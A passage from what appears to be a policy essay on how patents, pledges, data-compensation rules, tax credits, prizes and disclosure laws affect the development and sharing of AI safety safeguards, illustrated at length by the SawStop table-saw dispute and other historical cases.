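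These results are weaker evidence against the anticommons than they look, because only about 5% of the academics regularly checked for relevant patents, and many may have infringed without knowing it. Patents rarely stopped the academics' research, seemingly in large part because scientists ignored them and owners didn't sue. If owners enforced their patents more strictly, or universities began checking for them, patents could stop more research.

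Scientists also have less legal protection than many of them assume. American judges have recognised an exception to patent rights for experiments since the early nineteenth century, but *Madey v. Duke University* (2002) made it very narrow. John Madey, a physicist, owned patents on equipment in the laser laboratory he ran at Duke. After he left, the university kept using the equipment and he sued. The Federal Circuit held that the exception covers only use "for amusement, to satisfy idle curiosity, or for strictly philosophical inquiry". The court reasoned that research is part of a university's business because it educates students and attracts grants, so it didn't matter that Duke wasn't seeking a profit.

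An academic group that built a patented classifier to look for weaknesses in it would probably infringe under this rule. The lab that owned the patent might welcome the free testing, but it could threaten to sue if it feared an embarrassing result. State universities such as Berkeley are largely immune from damages in patent cases, but private ones such as Stanford are not.

Many European countries have different rules for research. British law exempts experiments that relate to the subject matter of the invention, which generally means a researcher may study how a patented classifier works but may not use it as a tool in unrelated research. The United States has a broad exemption in one field, for work reasonably related to getting a drug or medical device approved. Congress could create a similar one for testing AI safeguards. It would barely reduce a patent's commercial value, since researchers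 who attack a classifier aren't selling a competing chatbot.

### From research to deployment

Most of these studies measure how patents affect research, but a safety technique protects people only when somebody runs it in a working system. A patent can block deployment without hindering research, because a company selling a product is easier to find than a scientist, has more money to lose and is more likely to have lawyers who check for patents.

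Laboratories that offer genetic tests have reported far more disruption from patents than academic scientists, who reported almost none. Mildred Cho and colleagues (2003), in *Effects of Patents and Licenses on the Provision of Clinical Genetic Testing Services*, surveyed the directors of American laboratories that test patients. A quarter said they had stopped offering a test because of a patent or licence, and about half said they had decided not to develop one for the same reason. These are the directors' own accounts, and some patients could presumably still get the test from the patent owner.

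A patent on a method for training models to refuse requests would block relatively few AI developers, because its owner could rarely tell who was using the method. It might still deter a cautious company whose lawyers had read the patent. Methods for protecting model weights are also hard to observe, and some may come built into chips or cloud services. A company that buys an authorised chip can normally use it without a separate licence from the same patent owner, but a developer that builds its own patented protection would need one.

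Among safety techniques, patents are most likely to block the use of screening classifiers, because a rival's use is easier to detect and a good system combines several ideas that different labs could own. A rival denied one of those ideas might still be able to screen its chatbot another way. For example, if Anthropic had patented its way of weighting a probe's errors, a competitor could train a probe differently. But the substitute might reject more harmless requests or cost more to run, and a developer under commercial pressure could respond by screening less.

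### Which developers would patents deter?

A rival lab with its own patents has the least to fear from a lawsuit, because it can afford to defend itself and can threaten a suit in return or agree to exchange licences. Judges also consider the public interest before ordering an infringer to stop, so a court might let the lab keep using a safeguard if it pays the patent owner. However, the European results suggest that the owner would be least willing to sell a licence to such a rival.

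A start-up has fewer options. A US patent case cost each side between about $650,000 and $5.5 million in 2009, according to figures that Gaessler and colleagues cite. A small company may drop a technique after one threatening letter, even if it would have won in court. Only one American study found that large patent owners block small firms in particular, and the European data didn't confirm it, but the difference in legal budgets is a good reason to take the finding seriously.

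Academic groups would probably continue their research as they do now, with little legal protection from infringement claims but few lawsuits. Their bigger difficulty is access to the models and data that labs keep private. Patents would be a greater obstacle if a university wanted to turn its research into a product, or if a company funding the work required a patent search first.

Developers that release their models' weights often publish how their models and safeguards work, which makes them easier to sue than a secretive lab. They also can't easily pay a fee per user, because they don't know how many people run their models. If a US patent covered the design of HaloGuard's classifiers, every American company that ran a downloaded copy could need a licence, including small ones that chose HaloGuard because it was free. Some would pay or risk being sued, and others would probably run the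 model without the classifier.

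## Histories of patented safety inventions

Statistical studies measure the average effect of patents on later work, but they rarely show how an owner decides whom to license, or what a regulator does when a patent covers the safest design. Case histories can show that something happens, such as an owner keeping a rival's safer product off the market, but not how often it happens, because people write about famous disputes rather than routine licences.

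### SawStop's invention

A table saw has a motor-driven blade that sticks up through a flat table, and the user pushes wood into it by hand. In 1999 Steve Gass, an amateur woodworker and patent attorney with a doctorate in physics, designed a way to stop the blade before it could take off a finger. It puts a small electrical signal on the blade. Skin conducts electricity better than dry wood, so a touch changes the signal, and the saw then jams an aluminium block into the blade, stopping it in less than five milliseconds. Adler (2017), in *Statement Of Commissioner Robert S. Adler on the CPSC Proposed Mandatory Standard*, recounts that Gass tested the system on hot dogs and then on his own finger, which needed only a band-aid. Adler was a member of the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the US agency that writes safety rules for consumer products.

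Gass patented the system and tried to license it to the established toolmakers. In 2002 he came close to a deal in which Ryobi would pay 3% of the wholesale price of each saw, rising to 8% if most of the industry signed up. That deal fell through, and talks with other companies stalled over who would pay if the brake failed. A lawyer for one toolmaker also warned that if any company adopted the brake, the others would have to follow or face lawsuits from injured customers. Gass and two colleagues had founded a company, SawStop, which began selling its own saws in November 2004.

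SawStop later became the side that refused to license. Stanley Black & Decker says that it, Bosch and Ryobi each asked for a licence in 2009, and that SawStop refused because it feared losing sales. *Companies Allege SawStop Refused to License Safety Tech* (Stuart, 2024) quotes letters between SawStop and another toolmaker, Grizzly. In 2011 Gass told Grizzly that royalties from Grizzly would earn SawStop less than selling the same number of saws itself. He added that SawStop would license every manufacturer if the government made such systems compulsory. When Grizzly asked again in 2023, SawStop's chief executive answered, "I don't see a licensing agreement in our near future."

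Grizzly chose which letters to publish, but the letters plainly state the motive, which is that owners of valuable inventions don't want to equip their competitors. Gaessler and colleagues inferred the same motive from European patent data.

### The case against Bosch

In 2015 Bosch introduced a saw called the REAXX, which also sensed skin but used an explosive cartridge to pull the blade below the table. SawStop complained to the US International Trade Commission, which can bar imports that infringe US patents. SawStop accused Bosch of infringing six patents but later dropped two, and a judge found that the REAXX infringed two of the remaining four. In January 2017 the commission barred imports of the infringing saws and ordered Bosch's American subsidiary to stop selling those it had already imported. The commission's *Certain Table Saws Incorporating Active Injury Mitigation Technology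 and Components Thereof* (2019) reprints the rulings.

The law required the trade commission to consider public health first. The commission accepted that the technology could save people from serious injury, but reasoned that buyers could still get SawStop's comparable saw, which cost $1,299, while the REAXX cost $1,499. It also noted that saws with such systems made up less than 1% of the market. The toolmakers' trade group warned that the order could harm competition if the CPSC later required the technology on every saw, but the commission declined to speculate about that. Three months later, the CPSC voted to propose such a requirement.

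So the trade commission considered one supplier enough. This makes some sense for saws, because buyers can protect their own fingers by choosing a safer saw. It makes much less sense for a classifier that stops a chatbot from helping with chemical weapons, because the victims of an attack can't choose which chatbot the attacker uses.

Bosch and SawStop eventually reached an agreement, but Bosch never resumed US sales of the REAXX, according to ENR's *Safety Commission Drops Planned Consumer Table Saw Rule*. Other designs may have stayed in the laboratory. According to the Power Tool Institute's *Facts About CPSC’s Proposed Table Saw Rule*, the trade group's members jointly developed a skin-sensing system that reacts faster than SawStop's, but anyone who sold it could expect a patent suit costing each side at least $7 million to $10 million. The institute represents SawStop's competitors,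 so its comparison warrants some caution. However, a CPSC commissioner who supported the rule also thought the joint venture had produced workable technology, according to CPSC's *Historic Table Saw Rule Could Provide Greatest Net Benefits of Any Rule*.

### Two decades of argument over a rule

Gass and his colleagues had petitioned the CPSC for a safety rule in April 2003, before they had sold any saws. The agency asked for public comments in 2011 and proposed a rule in 2017. Under this proposal, a probe standing in for a finger would approach the spinning blade at one metre per second, and the blade could cut it no deeper than 3.5 millimetres. Any design that passed this test would be legal. The Federal Register's *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023) sets out a revised version, which the CPSC expected to prevent or lessen about 49,000 injuries a year,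 with net benefits of $1.28 billion to $2.32 billion.

Opponents doubted that anyone could pass the test without infringing SawStop's patents. SawStop disputed this, and CPSC staff thought several other approaches were possible. But Gass had reportedly told the commissioners to assume that no manufacturer could avoid his patents. Stanley Black & Decker also quoted him as saying SawStop had "tried to patent everything that we could".

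Adler thought the problem was manageable. SawStop had promised to charge no more than 8% of a saw's wholesale price. CPSC staff expected this fee to add $37 to $57 to the cost of a typical small saw. Licences for the whole industry would cost $30 million to $35 million a year, while table saw injuries cost the public about $4 billion.

Rivals wanted SawStop to commit to licensing on "fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory" terms, a promise companies often make when an industry standard relies on their patents. Adler replied that the CPSC had no power to demand this. He also feared that the parties would argue for years about what was fair, leaving the agency with no fixed fee to use in its cost estimates.

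His confidence in SawStop's promise soon looked premature. Two months after his statement, the German company TTS bought SawStop. In 2019 TTS's chief executive told the CPSC that it was no longer simple to say what a licence would include.

On 28 February 2024, SawStop (2024) offered to dedicate US patent 9,724,840 to the public, so that anyone could use the invention freely, on the day a proposed government rule took effect. The rule would make every competitor adopt a safety system like SawStop's. Woodshop News' *SawStop offers patent as CPSC considers rule* reports that SawStop's chief executive said opponents had called the patent their main obstacle, but also that a rule was probably many years from taking effect. The patent runs until 2033. SawStop would therefore give up nothing unless the rule took effect first, and the offer covered one of its more than 100 patents.

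In May 2024 SawStop sued Felder, an Austrian company, over three of its other patents. Felder's system senses an approaching hand and drops the blade before contact, and CPSC staff had named it as a possible alternative to SawStop's. *Statement of Commissioners Peter A. Feldman and Douglas Dziak* (2024) said the suit showed that SawStop was "very much a gatekeeper" and that a rule would cost consumers more than the agency had believed. SawStop and Felder settled that July, according to Patsnap's *SawStop vs. Felder KG*. Two members of Congress had meanwhile introduced a bill to delay any rule until five years after SawStop's patents expired or became open to other manufacturers.

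The CPSC announced in August 2025 that it was dropping the rule along with several others. Feldman, by then its acting chairman, said the agency would not "hand unfair market advantages to foreign competitors". The withdrawal became formal on 29 September (Federal Register, 2025), so more than two decades after the petition, no federal rule requires table saws to sense skin. The CPSC would have to publish a new proposal to try again.

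Patents were only one of the objections. The rule would have made cheap saws much more expensive, and one CPSC study suggested that newer blade guards already reduced the risk, although injury totals hadn't fallen since those guards became standard in 2010. The toolmakers had also turned down the technology when Gass was eager to license it. The rule might have failed even without the patents, but they gave its opponents an argument unrelated to whether the brake worked.

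The patents also did some good. They helped three people without a factory build a company around the idea, and they gave that company a reason to spend years pushing for a rule that the CPSC thought would prevent tens of thousands of injuries.

### Volvo's seat belt and Davy's lamp

Volvo had a similar right to exclude others from its seat belt design but let other carmakers use it without paying. Nils Bohlin, an engineer who had worked on aircraft ejector seats, joined the company in 1958. Many belts then crossed only the lap, which left the upper body free to fly forward. Bohlin ran one strap across the chest and another across the hips, and joined them low beside the seat so a driver could fasten both with one hand. Volvo began fitting the belt in 1959 and received a US patent in 1962.

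Regulators could then require shoulder belts without making Volvo's competitors depend on its permission. The United States required them in the front seats of most new cars from 1968. But free access to the design didn't make drivers wear the belts, and no American state required adults to wear them until New York passed a law in 1984.

Volvo could let other carmakers use its seat belt patent for free because its business was selling cars, and the belt was only one part of a car. SawStop's whole business depended on its brake. AI labs seem more like Volvo, since customers pay for a capable model and the safeguard comes with it. But a lab that wants to be known as the only safe supplier has the same reason as SawStop to refuse licences.

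Humphry Davy never sought a patent for his miners' safety lamp. After an explosion killed 92 people at Felling colliery in north-east England in 1812, a local society asked Davy, a famous chemist, for help. In 1815 he found that a flame surrounded by fine wire gauze would not ignite gas outside it, because the metal carries away the heat. A colliery manager told him a patent could earn him £5,000 to £10,000 a year. Davy refused, saying he wanted only to serve humanity, and published the design. Grateful mine owners later gave him silver worth about £2,500.

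George Stephenson and Humphry Davy independently developed safety lamps at almost the same time. Their supporters argued bitterly about who deserved the credit, but miners could use either lamp. If one inventor had held a broad patent, he might have been able to stop miners from using the other's lamp.

The lamp didn't make mining safer overall. In 1835 a parliamentary committee found that explosions in the region had killed more people in the 18 years after the lamp's introduction than in the 18 years before. One reason was that mine owners used it to open seams that had been too gassy to work. In Stafford and colleagues' model, states may likewise take on new risks once a technology becomes safer.

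### Surgeons and patented operations

Courts sometimes invalidate patent claims when the owner tries to enforce them. Samuel Pallin, an eye surgeon in Arizona, devised a V-shaped cut for cataract surgery that healed without stitches, and patented it in 1992. He asked other surgeons for royalties, and in 1993 he sued Jack Singer, a surgeon in Vermont, along with Singer's clinic. Singer argued that surgeons had used similar cuts before Pallin applied for his patent. *Pallin v. Singer* ended in March 1996 with an agreed court order that declared the disputed claims invalid, so Pallin never stopped Singer from using the cut.

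Doctors' organisations had campaigned against such patents, and Congress acted later that year. An inventor can still patent a surgical method, but can't obtain damages or a court order against a doctor who performs it, or against the doctor's hospital. The exemption doesn't cover infringing uses of patented drugs or devices. Courts have applied this law in only a handful of reported cases, though it may also have discouraged patent holders from suing in the first place.

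Congress could shield developers who run a patented safeguard in the same way, but a lab would then have almost nothing to gain from the patent. Companies that sell patented drugs and devices to hospitals still get paid, while a screening classifier has almost no market beyond the developers the law would shield.

### Compulsory licences for pollution controls

Since 1970, the Clean Air Act has allowed a federal court to order a patent owner to license a pollution control on reasonable terms. The Attorney General must first certify that companies need the patented invention to meet certain emission limits and can't otherwise reasonably obtain the right to use it, that they have no reasonable alternative, and that lack of access to the invention could seriously reduce competition or lead to a monopoly.

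No court appears to have ever ordered such a licence. The threat may have persuaded owners to license voluntarily, or the conditions may be so demanding that nobody tries, and the record fits both explanations. Still, the CPSC had no comparable power when it considered the table saw rule, and Adler responded to fears of a monopoly mainly by pointing to a promise, which SawStop could try to reinterpret.

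### When courts let an infringer continue

In most US patent cases, a judge can refuse to stop an infringer and award money instead. In *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), a jury had found that eBay infringed a patent on selling goods online. Courts at the time ordered infringers to stop almost automatically. The Supreme Court held that the owner must first show four things:

- it has suffered harm that can't be undone;
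- money would not be adequate compensation;
- the balance of hardship between the two sides favours an order;
- an order would not harm the public interest.

Judges refuse injunctions fairly often, but mostly when the patent owner doesn't compete with the infringer. The legal scholar Christopher Seaman examined disputed requests for injunctions from 2006 to 2013 and found that judges granted about 73%. Companies that mainly enforce patents won 16% of the time, while other owners won about 80%. A lab that sued a direct rival would therefore have a good chance of getting an injunction.

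A court may decline to ban an infringing product if the ban would harm public health. In 2009 a judge in Arizona let the manufacturer Gore keep selling artificial blood vessels that infringed a competitor's patent, because surgeons relied on them, and ordered Gore to pay royalties instead. An AI developer whose safeguard infringed a patent could make the same argument, but it would have to pay for a trial and lose before learning whether the argument worked.

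Bosch couldn't rely on *eBay* because the trade commission follows its own statute. The commission has refused all relief on public-interest grounds only three times, most recently in 1984. An AI lab probably couldn't use the commission against a rival's model, since the Federal Circuit decided in 2015 that the commission has no power over data sent electronically. Disputes over software safeguards would mostly go to ordinary courts, where *eBay* applies.

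### Patents and safety mandates

SawStop openly asked for a rule that would have made its patents more valuable, and the oil company Unocal was accused of doing something similar in secret. In the early 1990s, Unocal gave California's air regulator research on cleaner gasoline while the state was writing a new fuel standard. The Federal Trade Commission later alleged that Unocal had presented the research as free for anyone to use while seeking patents that overlapped with the standard. After refiners rebuilt their plants to comply, Unocal demanded royalties, and in 1997 a jury awarded it 5.75 cents per infringing gallon. Unocal gave up the patents in 2005 to settle the commission's case and allow Chevron to buy it.

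The same could happen with AI. Suppose a regulator is considering a rule that chatbots must screen their answers for help with chemical weapons, and one lab has patented the cheapest way to do it. That lab has a reason to lobby for the rule and to suggest wording that fits its own method. Competitors that would otherwise have accepted the rule may object that it favors a monopolist. A regulator that can't tell what the patents cover may decide to do nothing. Rejecting the rule merely because its sponsor would profit would be just as wrong, since the sponsor may be right about the danger.

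Regulators can reduce the problem by specifying a result instead of a method. A rule could require that expert testers fail to extract detailed weapons advice within a set number of hours. The CPSC took this approach, and opponents argued that SawStop's patents covered so many ways of passing the test that the rule effectively required the company's design. A lab would find it harder to get patent claims that broad today, because *Alice* and *Amgen* have made courts less willing to uphold them.

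A regulator should also settle the licensing terms before it proposes a rule, while the patent owner still has something to gain by agreeing. SawStop's promises show that such an agreement should cover every relevant patent, bind anyone who later buys the company and set a maximum fee. A legislature could add a compulsory licence, like the one in the Clean Air Act, for use if talks fail.

Delay would do more damage in AI than it did in woodworking. The CPSC took 14 years to propose a rule after SawStop's petition, but the brake was still just as useful. Anthropic replaced its first classifier design within about a year, so even a two-year patent dispute could leave a regulator requiring a safeguard that attackers had already learned to beat.

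## Schemes that reward disclosure without a full right to exclude

SawStop could decide which rivals used its invention, and the CPSC had no power to overrule it. Other schemes try to spread technical knowledge without giving its owner that much control. In some, patent owners promise not to sue. Others pay companies for disclosing what they know, or protect them from lawsuits if they share it. The table compares six of them:

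| Scheme | What companies must disclose | What they receive | Who may use the result | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's patent pledge | Nothing beyond its patents | Goodwill | Anyone outside its exceptions | OpenAI has had few patents to apply it to |
| Shared AI License Foundation (SAIL) | Nothing beyond their patents | A licence to other members' patents | Members | Nine companies took part at launch in 2026 |
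| Eco-Patent Commons | Nothing beyond their patents | Good publicity | Anyone, for environmental purposes | It closed in 2016 with little sign of wider use |
| US pesticide data rules | Safety studies, to a regulator | Exclusive use, then payment | Later applicants who offer to pay | Companies use them routinely and often dispute the price |
| AI security tax credit | Research findings, with redactions | 25% of qualifying spending | Anyone | It is still a proposal |
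| US cyber threat law of 2015 | Nothing, since sharing is voluntary | Protection from some lawsuits | Whoever receives the information | Sharing through the main federal system fell sharply |

### Promises not to enforce patents

OpenAI's promise to use its patents only defensively doesn't protect anyone who engages in "activities that harm us or our users". The law firm MBHB argues in *OpenAI's patent licensing "promise" is not what it seems* (2024) that this exception could cover a company that competes with OpenAI, criticises it or sells its customers an unreliable model. That reading is probably too broad, because OpenAI also says in its promise that it supports other people's efforts to use and develop AI models, and a promise that excluded every competitor would be almost worthless. But a researcher who published a way around OpenAI's safeguards could reasonably worry that OpenAI would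 consider this harmful.

MBHB also argues that a statement on a website isn't a contract, so OpenAI could withdraw it at any time and a developer couldn't use it as a defence in court. The UK High Court gave more weight to a similar promise in 2024. Moderna had announced in October 2020 that it wouldn't enforce its Covid-19 patents against other vaccine makers during the pandemic. The court held that competitors could rely on this as permission, but only until Moderna narrowed the promise in March 2022. If American courts took the same view, a developer that adopted an OpenAI safeguard wouldn't be liable for past use, but might have to pay or stop using it once OpenAI withdrew its promise.

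The pledge also covers very little. In October 2024, MBHB found only 11 granted US patents belonging to OpenAI and concluded that the company relied mainly on trade secrets.

SAIL goes further, because its members sign an agreement. Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, IBM and the drug company Genentech launched it in April 2026. Members license one another to use their patents on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, and on supporting software. *Foundational AI patent commons may add fuel to race for market leadership* (Scherer, 2026) reports that the licence covers model training but not hardware, user interfaces, applications or field-specific versions of a model. According to *Patent Licensing for AI Foundation Models* (CMS, 2026), the licence is worldwide and royalty-free, but members can't pass it on to anyone else. Membership costs $25,000 a year, with discounts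 for smaller companies.

This licence would probably cover a patented method of refusal training, but it would not cover weight protection built into a chip. A screening classifier is harder to place, because it could count either as software that supports the model or as part of an application.

The nine companies at launch included Block and Figma as members, and eBay and TD Bank as board observers, according to ip fray's *IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic among founders of first-ever patent licensing group*. Scherer cites LexisNexis data showing that IBM holds about 60% of the patents that would qualify, Microsoft 32% and Anthropic 0.3%. Anthropic therefore gets access to more than 300 times as many patents as it contributes. Scherer says the group's 33,000 patents cover foundational AI, but ip fray gives that number for everything the group's companies have filed or acquired since 2019,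 so the licence probably covers far fewer.

Scherer (2026) reports in *Microsoft’s Choi says AI needs new IP playbook* that OpenAI, Alphabet, Nvidia and xAI hadn't joined SAIL as of April, and that SAIL was still looking for members in late May. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Scherer that several top firms want to keep their tools proprietary because the tools give them an advantage. If West is right, labs with more valuable techniques have less reason to join.

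SAIL's founders mainly want to avoid lawsuits, especially from firms that buy patents to sue. The licence should help, since anyone who buys a patent normally has to respect the licences its previous owner granted. It might also help members learn from one another, because an engineer at Meta can read IBM's patents on model training without fearing triple damages for using what they describe.

However, members don't have to patent anything new, explain their techniques any better than their patents already do, or supply code, data or advice. If Anthropic patents a training method that the licence covers, Microsoft and Meta can use it for free, which they couldn't do if Anthropic kept it secret. SAIL therefore makes secrecy more attractive for a technique that gives a member an advantage over other members.

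### The Eco-Patent Commons

IBM, Nokia, Sony and Pitney Bowes started the Eco-Patent Commons in 2008 to spread environmental technology. It grew to 13 companies, which promised not to enforce 248 patents on 94 inventions against people who used them to help the environment. *Green Technology Diffusion* (Contreras, Hall and Helmers, 2018) matched these inventions with similar unpledged ones and compared how often later patents cited each group. The pledged inventions received about 25% fewer citations both before and after the pledge.

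Contreras and colleagues also contacted inventors whose patents had cited a pledged one. Ten answered, all from companies that belonged to the commons, and none knew that the earlier patent was free to use. The sample is tiny, but if engineers at IBM and Bosch hadn't heard of their own employers' scheme, outsiders probably didn't know much about it either.

The commons kept no record of its users, so Contreras and colleagues could rely only on citations. Its organisers had not required users to register because they thought it would deter them. The lack of records later made the scheme hard to defend inside the member companies, because nobody could point to a success.

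The inventions may not have been very good. By July 2017 the owners had let 38% of the patents lapse by not paying the fees. Contreras and colleagues also blame the lack of practical help. Several company representatives had expected the users to be in developing countries, but the commons contained no patents in low-income countries and only a few in middle-income ones. People in most of the developing world were therefore already free to use the inventions, so a promise not to enforce the patents made no difference to them.

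Pledges seem to work better when people already know how to use the technology. In 2005 IBM promised not to enforce 500 patents against open-source programmers, and other companies made similar promises. Wen, Ceccagnoli and Forman found in 2013 that more start-ups then released open-source products in the software markets these pledges covered. The programmers already had working code and needed only assurance that they would not be sued. Developers who build classifiers from published papers, as HaloGuard's developers did, are in a similar position. A pledge is of little use for a technique a lab has never explained.

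### Paying for safety data

US pesticide law pays companies for evidence about risk, which patents can't cover. To sell a new pesticide, a company must give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) studies of its effects on health and the environment. By the early 1980s, Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on such studies. A rival that wants to sell the same chemical can repeat the studies or rely on the first company's.

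EPA's *Pesticide Registration Manual* (2021) explains when a company may rely on a rival's studies. Suppose a company submits its studies in 2027 and the agency registers its new pesticide in 2029. Until 2039, a rival needs the company's permission to rely on those studies. From 2039 to 2042, the rival needs only to offer payment, and after that it can rely on them for free.

Under the statute, which govinfo reproduces, either company can demand binding arbitration if the two haven't agreed on a price within 90 days of the rival's offer. According to EPA, courts can review an arbitrator's decision only for fraud or other misconduct. The law doesn't say how to calculate the price, which has caused a lot of trouble. In a dispute described in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *PPG Industries, Inc. v. Stauffer Chemical Co* (1986), arbitrators awarded Stauffer $1,465,000,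 half of what its tests had cost, plus 15 cents for every pound of the weedkiller butylate that PPG sold from 1983 to 1992. PPG argued that it should owe only a share of the testing costs, and nothing for the benefit of reaching the market sooner. Collecting the money can also be difficult. According to JD Supra's *U.S. District Court Affirms FIFRA Arbitration Award*, data owners increasingly ask courts to enforce these awards.

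The rival doesn't have to read the studies, because the regulator already has them, so the scheme is good at preventing duplicate tests but teaches the rival very little. A separate part of the law lets members of the public request health and safety data. It generally protects manufacturing processes from disclosure, and the regulator can't give the data to representatives of multinational pesticide companies without the owner's consent.

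A similar arrangement could work for tests of AI safeguards. Suppose a regulator required developers to show that expert attackers had failed to defeat their classifiers. A start-up using Anthropic's design could then pay for a share of Anthropic's tests instead of hiring its own attackers for 1,700 hours. Anthropic would earn something from evidence it had already gathered but would have no right to stop the start-up from using the design.

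The comparison with pesticides has two weaknesses. Companies must submit data to register a new pesticide before they can sell it in the United States, whereas American AI developers generally don't need a regulator's approval to release a model. Test results also apply less widely in AI. Butylate is the same molecule whichever company sells it, but a classifier that protects one chatbot may fail on another.

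### Tax credits and prizes

Tax credits could pay labs to publish without requiring a new approval process. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive* proposes a 25% credit for spending on AI security and responsible development. To qualify, a company would have to publish its research findings, with redactions for security, maintain a public policy on managing risk, and spend more than it did the year before.

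It isn't clear whether the credit would apply to all of this spending or only to the increase. A lab that raised its safety spending from $100 million to $120 million would get $30 million in the first case and $5 million in the second. The $30 million would mostly pay for work the lab was already doing.

A more serious problem is that the credit rewards spending whether or not anyone can use the results. A lab could publish a vague summary and keep the training recipe to itself, and tax officials would struggle to tell that anything was missing. The proposal by Americans for Responsible Innovation lets the tax authorities consult expert agencies, but it doesn't require anyone to check that a published technique works. The credit also wouldn't give labs a reason to publish techniques they developed years ago, because it applies only to new spending.

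Prizes pay for results instead, and some of the best known have required disclosure. In 1714 the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a practical way to find longitude at sea. After John Harrison built a watch that was accurate enough, Parliament decided in 1765 that he would get half the money only after explaining how it worked, and the rest only once further watches had shown that others could reproduce it. Harrison took the watch apart in front of six experts. One of them, Larcum Kendall, spent more than two years making a copy, which Captain Cook used and praised on his second voyage. But Harrison felt that the government had changed the rules after he had won, and he received most of the remaining money only in 1773, when he was about 80.

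In 2006 Netflix offered $1 million to the first team that could improve its predictions of film ratings by 10%. The winners had to give Netflix a non-exclusive license to their method and publicly describe how it worked. A team won in 2009, but Netflix never used the complete system because the small gain in accuracy didn't justify the engineering work.

A prize for AI safeguards could have the same problem if a method did well on the contest's test but was too expensive or annoying to use. Anthropic's prototype classifier refused too many harmless requests to be usable, but it would have won a contest that measured only resistance to attack. The sponsor would also have to keep changing the attacks, or entrants would learn to block only the ones they had seen.

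### Legal protection for companies that share

Some labs say they would share more if they were sure it was legal. American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) argues that even an unlikely lawsuit can deter labs from working together on safety. Anthropic has asked the government to clarify what the law allows.

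Congress addressed a similar concern in computer security with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies exchange information about threats and defences without violating antitrust law. The act also shields them from some other lawsuits and lets information they give the government remain a trade secret. Felstead suggests that the act might already cover some AI safety research, but recommends a clear exemption. A newly discovered jailbreak looks a lot like the threats the act describes, but a recipe for refusal training doesn't.

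This protection didn't produce a steady flow of information. A government inspector reported in 2024 that threat indicators shared through the main federal system fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, after a major contributor stopped taking part. Congress also let the act lapse for several weeks in 2025 and revived it only temporarily, so companies couldn't rely on it in long-term plans.

Another law, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, reduces the legal risk of joint research. Courts must weigh the research's benefits against its harms, and companies that report a project to the government pay only for the harm they cause if they lose an antitrust lawsuit, instead of three times as much. The act doesn't cover agreements to restrict output, so it may not protect a plan in which labs would all pause development after discovering a dangerous ability. Felstead treats this as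 one of the hardest cases.

Sharing a safety technique carries much less antitrust risk than agreeing to stop work, and labs have already done some of it. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025 without a special exemption. A lab that publishes a technique for everyone isn't making a private agreement with its competitors, so antitrust protection would help most with private sharing. It would do little for a lab that keeps a technique secret to stay ahead of competitors.

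### Laws that require disclosure

A government could also order labs to publish. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and to report on those risks when they release new models. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, takes a similar approach. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but it gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories send detailed safety documents to an EU office and publish summaries where necessary.

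These rules call for plans and test results, so they cover evidence about risk better than patents do. They don't require a lab to explain a safeguard well enough for someone else to build it, and they let companies keep trade secrets out of the public versions. Under SB 53, a developer has to describe the nature of its redactions, justify them as far as it can, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

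Hattingh examined four state bills in September 2025, including early versions of the California and New York laws, and found their redaction rules too generous. A lab could redact the whole description of a testing method if the basic idea would let a competitor copy it. It could also hide embarrassing information by calling it a trade secret, and no official would have to check the claim. Hattingh recommended banning such redactions when the public needs the information to understand a catastrophic risk, and having the state's attorney general review disputed ones. SB 53 became law without a public-interest exception of this kind.

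The main constitutional obstacle to a stricter law comes from *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto objected when Congress let EPA disclose its pesticide data and use it to evaluate rivals' applications. The U.S. Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, and that whether the government had taken them depended largely on what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it submitted the data:

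| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law said at the time | Would disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | Nothing about keeping safety data secret | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | EPA had to protect data that qualified as trade secrets | Possibly |
| From 1 October 1978 | EPA could disclose safety data | No |

After 1978, Monsanto knew the terms and chose to submit data in return for permission to sell its products, which the Court said "can hardly be called a taking". Even for the middle period, the government could disclose the data if it paid. The Court overturned an order that had blocked the law and left Monsanto free to seek compensation. It did not strike down part of the law, as Hattingh claims.

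The majority also reasoned that a company in a heavily regulated industry should expect the government to want its data one day. In a partial dissent reprinted by the O'Connor Institute, Justice O'Connor wrote that she was "frankly puzzled" by this reasoning. If regulation alone made secrecy unreasonable, Monsanto would have had no better claim after 1972 than before. Lower courts have sometimes favored companies. Hattingh describes a 2002 decision that protected cigarette ingredients because tobacco companies had traditionally been allowed to keep them secret.

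AI labs would have the strongest claim over techniques they developed while the law let them keep trade secrets. A law that applied only to future techniques would be easier to defend, especially if it offered labs something in return. Hattingh also worries that today's generous redaction rules could create an expectation of secrecy. If so, a legislature that wants more disclosure later should say so now.

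### Sharing only among labs

A lab might tell other labs about a safeguard that it would never publish. Sharing it privately would keep the details from attackers and let engineers explain the know-how that patents and papers leave out. Labs could also warn one another about a new attack within hours. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), Felstead suggests that labs could exchange training methods and reports of near misses, test one another's models, and lend smaller developers computing power for safety work.

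AI labs already share some information through the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The forum announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025, but Felstead notes that very few details about how it works are public. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the members exchange useful techniques or only general advice.

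If this replaced publication, outside researchers couldn't check the safeguards for mistakes, which Anthropic's experience suggests they are good at finding. Small companies, universities and foreign developers, who often need a good classifier most, would have to work out the same techniques themselves.

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, discuss a similar choice about whether to release whole models. They think some future models will be too dangerous to release freely, but they recommend giving researchers and auditors controlled access and setting standards for which components are safe to release. The same approach would suit safeguards. A lab could publish a classifier's design, let approved researchers test the working version, and tell only other developers who run similar classifiers about attacks that still succeed.

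### An illustrative design

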